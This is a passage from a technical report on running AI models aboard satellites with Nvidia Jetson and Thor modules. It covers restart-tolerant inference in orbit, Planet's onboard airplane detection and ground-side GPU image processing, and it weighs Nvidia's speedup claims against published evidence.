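The satellite may shut down the payload because of heat or to free up power for its radio. Its fault protection may also restart the payload after a software error or a bit flip. In the worst cases, Huang and colleagues saw one such restart a minute. They do not say how many of these restarts radiation caused.

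Each shutdown erases the working memory, so an ordinary program has to begin the question again. The team's software, OrbitWeaver, saves its progress to the drive in a different way at each stage:

1. While the model converts the image into tokens, OrbitWeaver saves the result after each layer. It can't finish the image piece by piece, because each part affects all the others.
2. While the model reads the image tokens and the question, OrbitWeaver saves after each block, which covers several layers and part of the input.
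3. While the model writes its answer, OrbitWeaver saves after every few tokens, since saving each one would more than double the time.
4. After a restart, OrbitWeaver uses checksums to reject any incomplete save. It then reloads the model and the saved data in an order that lets the GPU start computing before everything has arrived.

The test in orbit lasted 72 hours. Each satellite received 25 requests for Qwen3-VL 2B, a model with 2 billion weights, each with an input of about 32,000 tokens. The satellites shut the payloads down 91 times, interrupting 41 of the 50 requests, but all 50 finished within the 20-minute limit. In a separate run on Sat-1 without OrbitWeaver, the model was still reading its input after three periods of power.

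In ground tests with the same types of module, the saving added less than 5% to running time and energy use when there were no interruptions. With the shortest periods of power, OrbitWeaver was the only method that could finish running a model with 4 billion weights on the Orin NX. The competing methods spent each period reloading their data and made no further progress.

This is the strongest public evidence that Orin modules can do demanding work in orbit and recover from repeated losses of power. It does not test long-term reliability, because the 25 requests on each satellite, limited to 20 minutes each, took at most 8.3 hours. Huang and colleagues do not report whether the answers from orbit were correct, who operates the satellites, or who would use the results.

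Simple image filters need such software less. An AGX Orin would process the example satellite's coastal scene in about 10 seconds, which fits into most of these periods. The builder still has to make sure the satellite doesn't lose finished results when the power goes off.

### Planet's Pelican satellites

The clearest commercial use of Orin is on Planet's Pelican satellites, which take high-resolution images. In June 2024, Planet planned to fly a Jetson on Pelican-2 by the end of the year (Oxford, 2024, *Planet Labs Teams Up with NVIDIA for Enhanced Satellite Insights*). The satellite launched in January 2025.

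Fourteen months later, on March 25, 2026, a different Planet satellite, Pelican-4, photographed the airport at Alice Springs, Australia, from 500 km and used its Jetson Orin to detect airplanes in the image. Planet (2026) called this the first successful object detection aboard one of its spacecraft. Carrying a Jetson is therefore weak evidence that a satellite is already using it for AI.

Planet reports 80% accuracy on raw imagery, meaning images that ground software has not corrected. It does not say how many airplanes there were, how many false alarms the model produced, or exactly how it defines accuracy. A single airport also provides too little data to measure accuracy precisely. If the model found eight of ten airplanes, for example, its true detection rate could be between about 44% and 97%. Planet says that the model is at an early stage and that the company is working to reduce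 both false alarms and missed airplanes.

Planet also described the test as one of the first times an imaging satellite had analyzed data as well as collecting it, and Via Satellite (2026) repeated this. The description somewhat overstates how new the test was for the industry, though it was a bigger step for Planet. Φ-sat-1, launched in 2020, screened its images for clouds, and CogniSAT-6 has detected ships.

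Planet wants to do much more of the work in orbit. A future satellite would detect objects, work out their map positions and send the results to the ground through other satellites, within minutes of taking the picture. The output would be map-referenced images and lists of objects that customers can load directly into mapping software. In March, Planet had shown only the detection step.

Planet's customers include intelligence organizations, government agencies, and companies in agriculture, forestry and finance. Its chief executive, Will Marshall, said faster results could matter for anything "from disaster response to security". Planet hopes to serve this market, but the announcement does not name a customer who already receives detections made on board.

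### Satellites with Xavier modules

Chaohu-1, a Chinese radar satellite launched in 2022, has a payload with a Jetson Xavier NX and an FPGA that connects it to the satellite's main computer. According to Wang and colleagues, operators upload a new model, and the main computer waits for a command, then switches the payload on, sets its clock and starts the program. It then collects the results for the next contact with the ground.

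The upload link runs at up to 1 Mbit/s, so a 20 MB model takes less than three minutes to send at full speed. In practice, the upload takes two or three orbits of about 90 minutes each, because the satellite can receive data only while in contact with a ground station.

Wang and colleagues measured the published speeds on an identical payload on the ground because they found tests in orbit too slow and inflexible. Chaohu-1 produces images at 100 Mbit/s or more. An image classifier without early exits processed 95.8 Mbit/s on the payload, slightly too slow to keep up. RedNet's early exits raised this to 103.9 Mbit/s, just above the satellite's minimum output. An object detector processed 133.9 Mbit/s without early exits.

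These figures suggest that a Xavier NX can roughly keep pace with Chaohu-1. They don't show how well it would interpret the satellite's radar images, because the researchers used public collections of aerial and satellite photographs. Radar images are grainy and show metal, water and buildings quite differently from photographs, so a model for Chaohu-1 would need its own training and testing.

Spiral Blue's SE-1 also carried a Xavier NX. *Learning in Orbit* cites a January 2024 news report on the mission's first operational data, a year after launch, but gives no speed or error rate.

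The American company Orbital Sidekick uses a larger module, the AGX Xavier, on satellites with hyperspectral cameras. These cameras record a scene in many narrow color bands, which can reveal the chemical signature of a gas or an oil spill. According to Nvidia's *Braced From Space*, the files can be up to 400 times as large as ordinary images, which makes onboard processing attractive. The company had launched five commercial satellites by May 2024, according to SatNews' *Satellite-based sensors provide valuable data for pipeline monitoring, crop production and more* (2024).

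In these reports, Orbital Sidekick mainly monitors pipelines. Its service found nearly 100 suspected methane leaks, 200 suspected liquid hydrocarbon leaks or contamination problems, and more than 300 cases of digging or construction. These numbers show that customers have a use for the data, but the Xavier's contribution is unclear because they cover the whole service, and Nvidia does not separate detections in orbit from later analysis on the ground. Nvidia also does not say how many of the suspected leaks were real.

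### Kepler, EDGX and Sophia Space

Kepler's chief executive, Mina Mitry, said in Nvidia's March release that the company uses Jetson Orin to manage and route data in its relay network. The module could, for example, help choose a path through the network as satellites move and links become busy. Mitry did not say which decisions the AI makes, how much it shortens delays, or when the first modules launched. The statement is evidence that Kepler uses Orin, but it isn't a test result.

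EDGX's Sterna, the flight computer with an Orin NX, launched in March 2026 on SpaceX's Transporter-16 mission. Nvidia now calls it "flight-proven" and suggests it for CubeSats and microsatellites. The term has no fixed threshold, and Nvidia does not say how long the computer has run, how often it restarted or which models it has processed. By December, Sterna had been in orbit for less than nine months, a small part of the five-year missions Nvidia mentions for it.

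Sophia Space so far has only a plan to run customers' own software on Orin computers in orbit. Because customers would decide what to process, the company needs to keep their programs from disturbing one another, as well as deal with heat and radiation. In March, its chief executive, Rob DeMillo, gave no launch date and named no customers.

### Firefly's lunar orbiter

Firefly Aerospace's second Moon mission, Blue Ghost Mission 2, has not launched, and the company gives 2027 as the earliest date. The mission combines a lander for the far side of the Moon with an orbiter called Elytra, and the Jetson is for the orbiter. Reports that simply place a Jetson "on Blue Ghost" can give the impression that it will land.

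The module will process images for Ocula, Firefly's planned Moon imaging service. Engineers have built the module into telescopes from the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and the telescopes have arrived at Firefly's spacecraft facility, according to Ex Terra's *On-Orbit Processing for Moon Imaging Service Introduced*. Nvidia says that after supporting the landing mission, Elytra will stay in lunar orbit for five years and continue to run Ocula.

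Firefly's customers range from NASA and the US Space Force to mining and energy companies, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Readies Jetson Robotics Platforms For A Moon Mission*. Firefly lists NASA, Fleet Space, Volta Space and the United Arab Emirates' space center as customers for the mission as a whole. They may be paying for transport to the Moon or for other instruments, so the list does not show who has ordered Ocula images.

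Five years near the Moon would be a much harder test than the missions flown so far. The Earth's magnetic field offers little protection there, and heavy ions make up more of the risk than they do at 500 km. Elytra could show how often a commercial module restarts in those conditions, if Firefly publishes the figures. The sources don't say which Jetson it carries, so the published Orin tests may not apply. Firefly is considering newer Nvidia hardware for later missions, and HotHardware names the Space-1 module as a likely candidate.

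### Has a Thor module flown?

As of early December 2026, there is no clear public evidence that any Thor module has been in orbit. The best candidate is Aethero's NxA computer, which Nvidia says "powers" Altus, a constellation for computing and communications in space. But the NxA can contain either Jetson Thor or Orin, and Nvidia does not say which one Altus uses or whether any Altus satellites have launched.

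The Zephyr Project credits Aethero's smaller computer, the NxN, with space flight heritage. The NxN contains an Orin NX, so any flight of it provides experience with Aethero's design and with Orin, but not with Thor.

Planet has at most a plan to use Thor on its Owl satellites. That plan comes from the AI-generated summary of Nvidia's December post, and Nvidia advises readers to verify important information in the summary. In its April announcement, Planet describes Owl as a "forthcoming" constellation and does not specify its processor. The plan is plausible, since Planet already uses Orin and could move much of its software to Thor.

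Jetson Orin has run models in orbit on at least three satellites: Pelican-4, Sat-1 and Sat-2. There is even less flight evidence for IGX Thor. Aitech, the only company named as developing it for space, had it only for work on the ground.

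## What is left to GPUs on the ground

The models that have run in orbit so far did narrow jobs, such as finding airplanes at one airport. Besides an image and a model, most products made from satellite images need elevation maps, weather data, labels or years of earlier images, nearly all of which are on Earth. Nvidia offers the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition for this processing on the ground and claimed in March that it was up to 100 times as fast as older systems.

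### The work that stays on Earth

Atmospheric correction removes the effect of the air between the ground and the camera. Air scatters some sunlight into the camera before it ever reaches the ground, and it weakens the light that does. In simplified form:

ground reflectance = (measured reflectance − part added by the air) ÷ share of light that gets through

If the camera measures a reflectance of 0.12, the air adds 0.05 and 80% of the light from the ground gets through, the ground's reflectance is (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.8 = 0.0875. Without this correction, a hazy day can look like a change in the crops. Some methods estimate the haze from the image itself, while others use weather data that a satellite would have to receive from the ground.

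Compositing combines the clear parts of several images into one cloud-free picture. If clouds cover a place on 60% of passes, and each pass is independent, the chance of no clear view is 8% after five passes and 0.6% after ten. A satellite would need to store all ten images to composite them on board.

Search covers far more data. According to Nvidia's *From Rainforests to Recycling Plants* (2026), Planet's archive holds 50 petabytes. That would fill 50,000 of the 1 TB recorders in the earlier example. Reading all of it at 10 GB/s would take 58 days, so even on the ground a search needs an index.

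Training needs labels and a lot of memory. A common method keeps about 16 bytes per weight, for the weight itself, its latest correction and a running record of earlier corrections. A model with a billion weights therefore needs 16 GB, all the memory of an Orin NX, before any images are loaded. Small networks are an exception, as the training run on the Moon pictures showed.

### Orthorectification step by step

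A camera that looks at an angle puts hilltops in the wrong place. From 20° off vertical, a point 500 m above the surrounding plain appears shifted by 500 × tan 20°, or 182 m. That is 182 pixels in the example satellite's images. PCI Geomatics' *GeoImaging Accelerator Ortho Performance Test Results* (2009), a white paper from a company that sells image-processing software, describes the correction in four steps:

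1. The software creates an empty map in which every pixel has a known east and north coordinate.
2. It looks up the height of the ground at each of these points in an elevation model.
3. It uses a mathematical model of the camera and orbit to calculate where the point appears in the original image. The answer usually falls between pixels, for instance at row 10,482.3 and column 7,115.6.
4. It blends the nearest original pixels into a value for the map pixel.

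In this example, the four nearest pixels get weights of 0.28, 0.42, 0.12 and 0.18. If their values are 100, 110, 120 and 130, the map pixel gets a value of 112.

The software works backward from the map to the image. Working forward can leave gaps in the map and put several image pixels in the same spot, as *Spacecube* (Watson and Jacobs, 2026) explains for cameras on drones.

Each map pixel can be computed independently, so a GPU can run the same instructions on thousands of them at once. The arithmetic is fairly light. The coastal scene has 400 million pixels and takes up 3.2 GB at 16 bits per value. If each pixel takes 200 operations, the whole scene needs 80 billion, which the RTX PRO 6000 could complete in under a millisecond at its peak rate. Reading the scene from the card's memory and writing the result back takes at least 4 milliseconds. Loading the scene from a drive at 7 GB/s takes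 almost half a second, so the GPU would be idle most of the time.

Software can also save work by calculating exact positions for only some pixels and estimating the rest. *On-Orbit Calibration of Danuri/PolCam. I. Geometric Calibration* (2025) describes this approach for images from a lunar orbiter. It reduces accuracy in rough terrain. In PCI Geomatics' test scenes, the worst error was 1.5 pixels when every fourth pixel was calculated and 4 pixels when every sixteenth was.

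Cities are harder because ordinary elevation models leave out buildings, so walls remain visible in the corrected image. *Semantic Labeling of Large-Area Geographic Regions Using Multi-View and Multi-Date Satellite Images* (2020) describes "true" orthorectification, which uses a model that includes buildings and trees and takes a second pass to mark the ground they hide.

A satellite could do the basic version. Heights for all the world's land at 30 m spacing, at two bytes per height, take up about 330 GB, a third of a 1 TB drive. But doing this onboard would not reduce the data to send. If the satellite only has to report ships, it can calculate map positions for a few dozen detections instead of 400 million pixels.

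Locating an image exactly also requires knowing where the camera pointed. At an altitude of 500 km, a pointing error of 0.01° shifts the image by 87 m. Software on the ground can correct this by matching the image to reference pictures. According to an AI-generated summary on Nvidia's developer site, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built such a system, PRIMUS, on computers with four Nvidia GPUs each and aimed to align an image within 30 seconds. The laboratory also planned to explore running it on the Jetson TX1, so this work could eventually move onboard.

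### The server card beside a satellite module

The RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition has 24,064 CUDA cores, compared with 1,024 on the Orin NX. Nvidia's data sheet gives 120 TFLOPS for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and a peak of 4,000 TFLOPS at FP4. Nvidia's product page lists the card's power draw as 400 to 600 W.

| | RTX PRO 6000 Server | IGX Thor (T5000) | AGX Orin 64GB | Orin NX 16GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
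| Memory | 96 GB, with ECC | 128 GB, with ECC | 64 GB | 16 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,597 GB/s | 273 GB/s | 205 GB/s | 102 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 600 W | 130 W | 60 W | 25 W |
| Bandwidth per watt | 2.7 GB/s | 2.1 GB/s | 3.4 GB/s | 4.1 GB/s |
| Peak FP4 throughput | 4,000 TFLOPS | 2,070 TFLOPS | Not supported | Not supported |

The card is much faster than the modules but not clearly more efficient. Both Orin modules can move more data per watt than the card, and Thor's FP4 rating per watt is more than twice the card's. The modules' power limits include a CPU, while the card's limit excludes the server it needs. These comparisons use maximum ratings, so measured efficiency could differ a good deal.

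GPUs on the ground have cheap power and cooling. The small satellite in the power example has 57,000 joules per orbit for AI, enough to run the card for 95 seconds. The card also has no fan and relies on the server to blow air through it, which is impossible in a vacuum.

### The "up to 100x" claim

Nvidia's March claim compares the card with "legacy CPU-based batch systems" for analyzing large image archives. The company did not name the CPU, the software or the images, and gave no running times. On its product page from before December, Nvidia listed three accelerated steps (compositing, orthorectification and atmospheric compensation) but again described no test. Further down, the same page omitted "up to" and "legacy" and called the card "100x faster than CPU-based systems". The current page has no such figure.

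The closest thing to a source is a three-month project with Planet. In its April article, Nvidia wrote that traditional systems could take 100 to 300 times as long as the new pipeline. Nvidia (2026) added in a post on X that the comparison covered decompression, orthorectification and AI analysis. Nvidia did not identify the CPU or the GPU in either text. In its release, Planet mentioned Nvidia's Blackwell platform, which includes many products besides this card.

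Planet also promised insights "in a few seconds instead of hours". Faster computing alone can hardly explain that, since a 300-fold speedup turns even one hour into 12 seconds. Part of the difference is probably the time images spend waiting to be processed in a batch. An operator could remove that wait by processing each image on arrival, even on a CPU.

Searches in December 2026 found no independent timing of the RTX PRO 6000 against a named CPU on these steps. Older tests of other hardware show how strongly the answer depends on the baseline. PCI Geomatics timed one 3 GB scene of Beijing on a workstation with a four-core CPU and two Nvidia GPUs:

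| Version | Time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Old software, exact positions for every fourth pixel | 706 s | – |
| New software, every pixel, one CPU thread | 609 s | 1.2 |
| The same with faster file handling and separate drives | 476 s | 1.5 |
| The same with several CPU threads | 141 s | 5.0 |
| One GPU | 94 s | 7.5 |
| Two GPUs | 80 s | 8.9 |

More than half of the improvement came before any GPU was used. One GPU was 1.5 times as fast as the best CPU version, and two were 1.8 times as fast. PCI Geomatics also reported an average speedup of 65, but this was measured against the old software set to calculate every pixel exactly, which the company itself considered too slow to be practical. CPUs and GPUs have changed greatly since 2009, so these ratios don't apply to current hardware.

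Watson and Jacobs, at the University of Memphis, make a claim closer to Nvidia's. They write that, with fast enough storage, their GPU program can place a complete set of drone images on a map in seconds, while users of the conventional method generally report hours. They have no stake in the RTX PRO 6000, but they were describing their own program. Because that program works differently from the conventional method and assumes flat ground, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the GPU.

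*GPU-accelerated Image Reduction Pipeline* (2020) reports a 42-fold speedup over an older pipeline for astronomical images. A version of the new pipeline rewritten for a CPU ran at only half the speed of the older one, but it used a single core. NV5 Geospatial's *ENVI Advances GPU Enabled Geospatial Processing* reports speedups of 8 to 40 times over "a standard CPU" for several tasks, and an older Nvidia page, *Accelerate GeoINT Applications*, advertised "10x or more".

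Memory speed explains much of this spread. A modern server CPU with 12 memory channels, each making 6.4 billion transfers of 8 bytes a second, can move 614 GB/s. The RTX PRO 6000 can move 2.6 times as much, so a step limited by memory speed cannot run much more than 2.6 times as fast as well-written CPU code. An old program running on one core may move only 10 to 20 GB/s, so a hundredfold gain over it is plausible.

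Any step left on the CPU also holds back the whole pipeline:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (share left on the CPU + share moved to the GPU ÷ GPU speedup)

If work that took 5% of the original time stays on the CPU and the rest runs 100 times as fast, the whole pipeline runs only about 17 times as fast. Planet's decision to put decompression on the GPU as well therefore looks sensible.

Nvidia's figure is therefore believable for a customer who replaces old, mostly single-core software with a pipeline that runs entirely on GPUs. A customer with efficient multicore software should expect much less, and should time both systems on the same images.

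### Software for the satellite and the ground

CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs, runs on the server card and on every Jetson, and is Nvidia's main link between them. GeoNeMo, released on December 1, includes "skills" for AI agents, which use a language model to plan a task and call other software to carry it out. For example, an analyst could ask which reservoirs shrank over the summer, and the agent would find the images, align them and run a model that marks water.

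Two libraries do much of the computing in Nvidia's open-source GeoNeMo toolkit. The cuGeo library handles pixel grids, outlines and map projections, while cuRF processes radar signals and simulates radar images (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia's Open GeoNeMo Toolkit Lets AI Agents Read Satellite Data*). The nonprofit Overture Maps Foundation is supplying 4.3 billion map features that agents can use to connect a detection to a real building or road.

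On launch day, Casterline listed Planet among the organizations "exploring" workflows with GeoNeMo agents, but Nvidia's technical post of the same day said Planet was adopting the toolkit. According to the technical post's AI-generated summary, Planet wants faster image preprocessing and embeddings for its Planet AI app. Neither post offers evidence that Planet's customers already depend on the toolkit.

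An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces from an image, and similar scenes get similar lists. Software can therefore find more places that look like a known illegal mine by comparing the mine's embedding with all the others, without opening the images. Nvidia puts Planet's total imagery at more than 300 billion square kilometers. At one 1,024-byte embedding per square kilometer, the index would take up about 307 TB, which is less than 1% of the archive but still far too much to store on a satellite.

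Planet is also applying CorrDiff, Nvidia's generative diffusion model, to images from its PlanetScope service. CorrDiff starts from noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture, guided here by the real image. Planet uses it for super-resolution, which produces finer detail than the camera recorded. The model has learned what such detail usually looks like, so the result may help someone interpret a landscape but cannot prove that a small boat was there. Running it on the satellite before the downlink also makes little sense, because doubling the resolution quadruples the number of pixels to send.

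Planet says it can run its new CUDA software in the cloud, at a ground station or in space on IGX Thor. In March, it said it had successfully tested the "IGX Jetson Thor module" for use in space and was integrating it into the next Pelican satellites and into Owl. That name combines two products, IGX Thor and Jetson Thor, and Planet did not describe the test, so it is unclear which one it used.

Moving the software to a smaller module takes more than copying it:

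| Part | What happens on a Jetson or IGX module |
|---|---|
| CUDA code for the calculations | Mostly carries over, but developers must recompile and retune it |
| The program around it | Developers must rebuild it for an Arm CPU if it ran on an Intel or AMD server |
| Trained weights | Carry over if they fit in memory |
| TensorRT version of the model | Developers must build it again for the module's GPU |
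| FP4 models | Can run on Thor; Orin needs a version in another format, with new accuracy tests |
| Memory management | The CPU and GPU share memory, so some copying disappears, but images may need smaller tiles |
| Elevation maps, weather data and reference images | Operators must store them on board or upload them |

Ground software is easier to move to Thor than to Orin because Thor's GPU belongs to the same generation as the server card's. But even Nvidia's own software doesn't always run on both ground and satellite hardware. The example program in Bartlett's *GPU-Accelerated Orthorectification with NVIDIA OptiX* officially supports only x86 computers (Intel and AMD), while Jetson modules use Arm. Nvidia's *CV-CUDA* documentation lists two image libraries, VPI mainly for embedded devices and cuCIM for fields such as remote sensing. A team that builds its ground pipeline on cuCIM may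 have to replace some functions before launch.

### A rule for dividing the work

Onboard processing is worthwhile if the result would otherwise arrive too late, or if it saves scarce downlink capacity. The satellite must also have the energy and any additional data the task needs, and the operator must be able to tolerate errors in the results. If any of these conditions isn't met, the work should stay on the ground.

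Energy rules out fewer onboard tasks than the energy used for processing alone would suggest, because transmitting the raw data takes energy too. Suppose that a radio draws 50 W at 1 Gbit/s. Sending the 2.4 GB coastal scene takes 19 seconds and about 960 joules, or 330 joules with Sentinel-2's compression. The building damage network would need about 120 joules for the same area. Processing on board saves energy only if the satellite then transmits for less time. If it still transmits throughout every pass, it uses slightly more energy but sends more useful data.

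| | Wildfire alert | Crop map | Ship search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 20 to 30 minutes | Weeks | Minutes for an alert, days for traffic statistics |
| Size of the result | A few hundred bytes | About 1/60 of ten raw images | A few kilobytes, or small pictures |
| Other data needed | Map of known heat sources | Elevation, atmosphere, a season of images, field labels | Coastlines; ships' transponder reports |
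| Energy on board | Up to about 3,000 J per scene | Not the deciding factor | About 170 J per scene on the Versal board |
| Costliest error | A missed fire | A wrong map, which is correctable if the images survive | A missed ship in a deleted image |
| Best place | Satellite first, then ground | Ground | Both |

**Wildfire alert.** The satellite should look for fires onboard. The figure of 3,000 joules per scene assumes that an AGX Orin runs at its full 60 W for 51 seconds, the time implied by Hu and colleagues' figures. The example satellite has enough energy to process about 18 such scenes per orbit, so the operator should choose dry, populated areas. A small onboard map of refineries and gas flares would prevent some false alarms. When the full image arrives after the alert, software on the ground can check it against weather data and other satellites' data and map the burned area precisely.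 A low detection threshold makes sense because missing a fire is much worse than briefly checking a false alarm.

**Crop map.** A crop map should be made on the ground because it needs data from more than one image. Wheat and barley can look alike on one day and different a month later, so the model needs a series of images with accurate positions and consistent colors. The finished map takes one byte per pixel, compared with 60 bytes for ten four-band images, but the satellite would have to store the whole season's images to produce it. The satellite should only compress the images and perhaps drop tiles that are completely covered by cloud. An extra hour of orthorectification doesn't matter to a farmer who waits weeks for the map, so the speed of the ground GPU matters mainly for cost.

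**Ship search.** How to divide the work between satellite and ground depends on the customer. A coast guard that wants to intercept a ship needs its position quickly. At 10 m/s, a ship could be anywhere within an area of about 4.5 km² after two minutes and about 37,000 km² after three hours. The satellite should therefore run ship detection on board and send the positions immediately, with small pictures if the link allows. Ground software can then compare the positions with transponder reports to pick out ships that are not broadcasting. For yearly traffic statistics, a consistent error rate matters much more than speed, so the operator should send down the images if the link can carry them and process them all on the ground with the same model.
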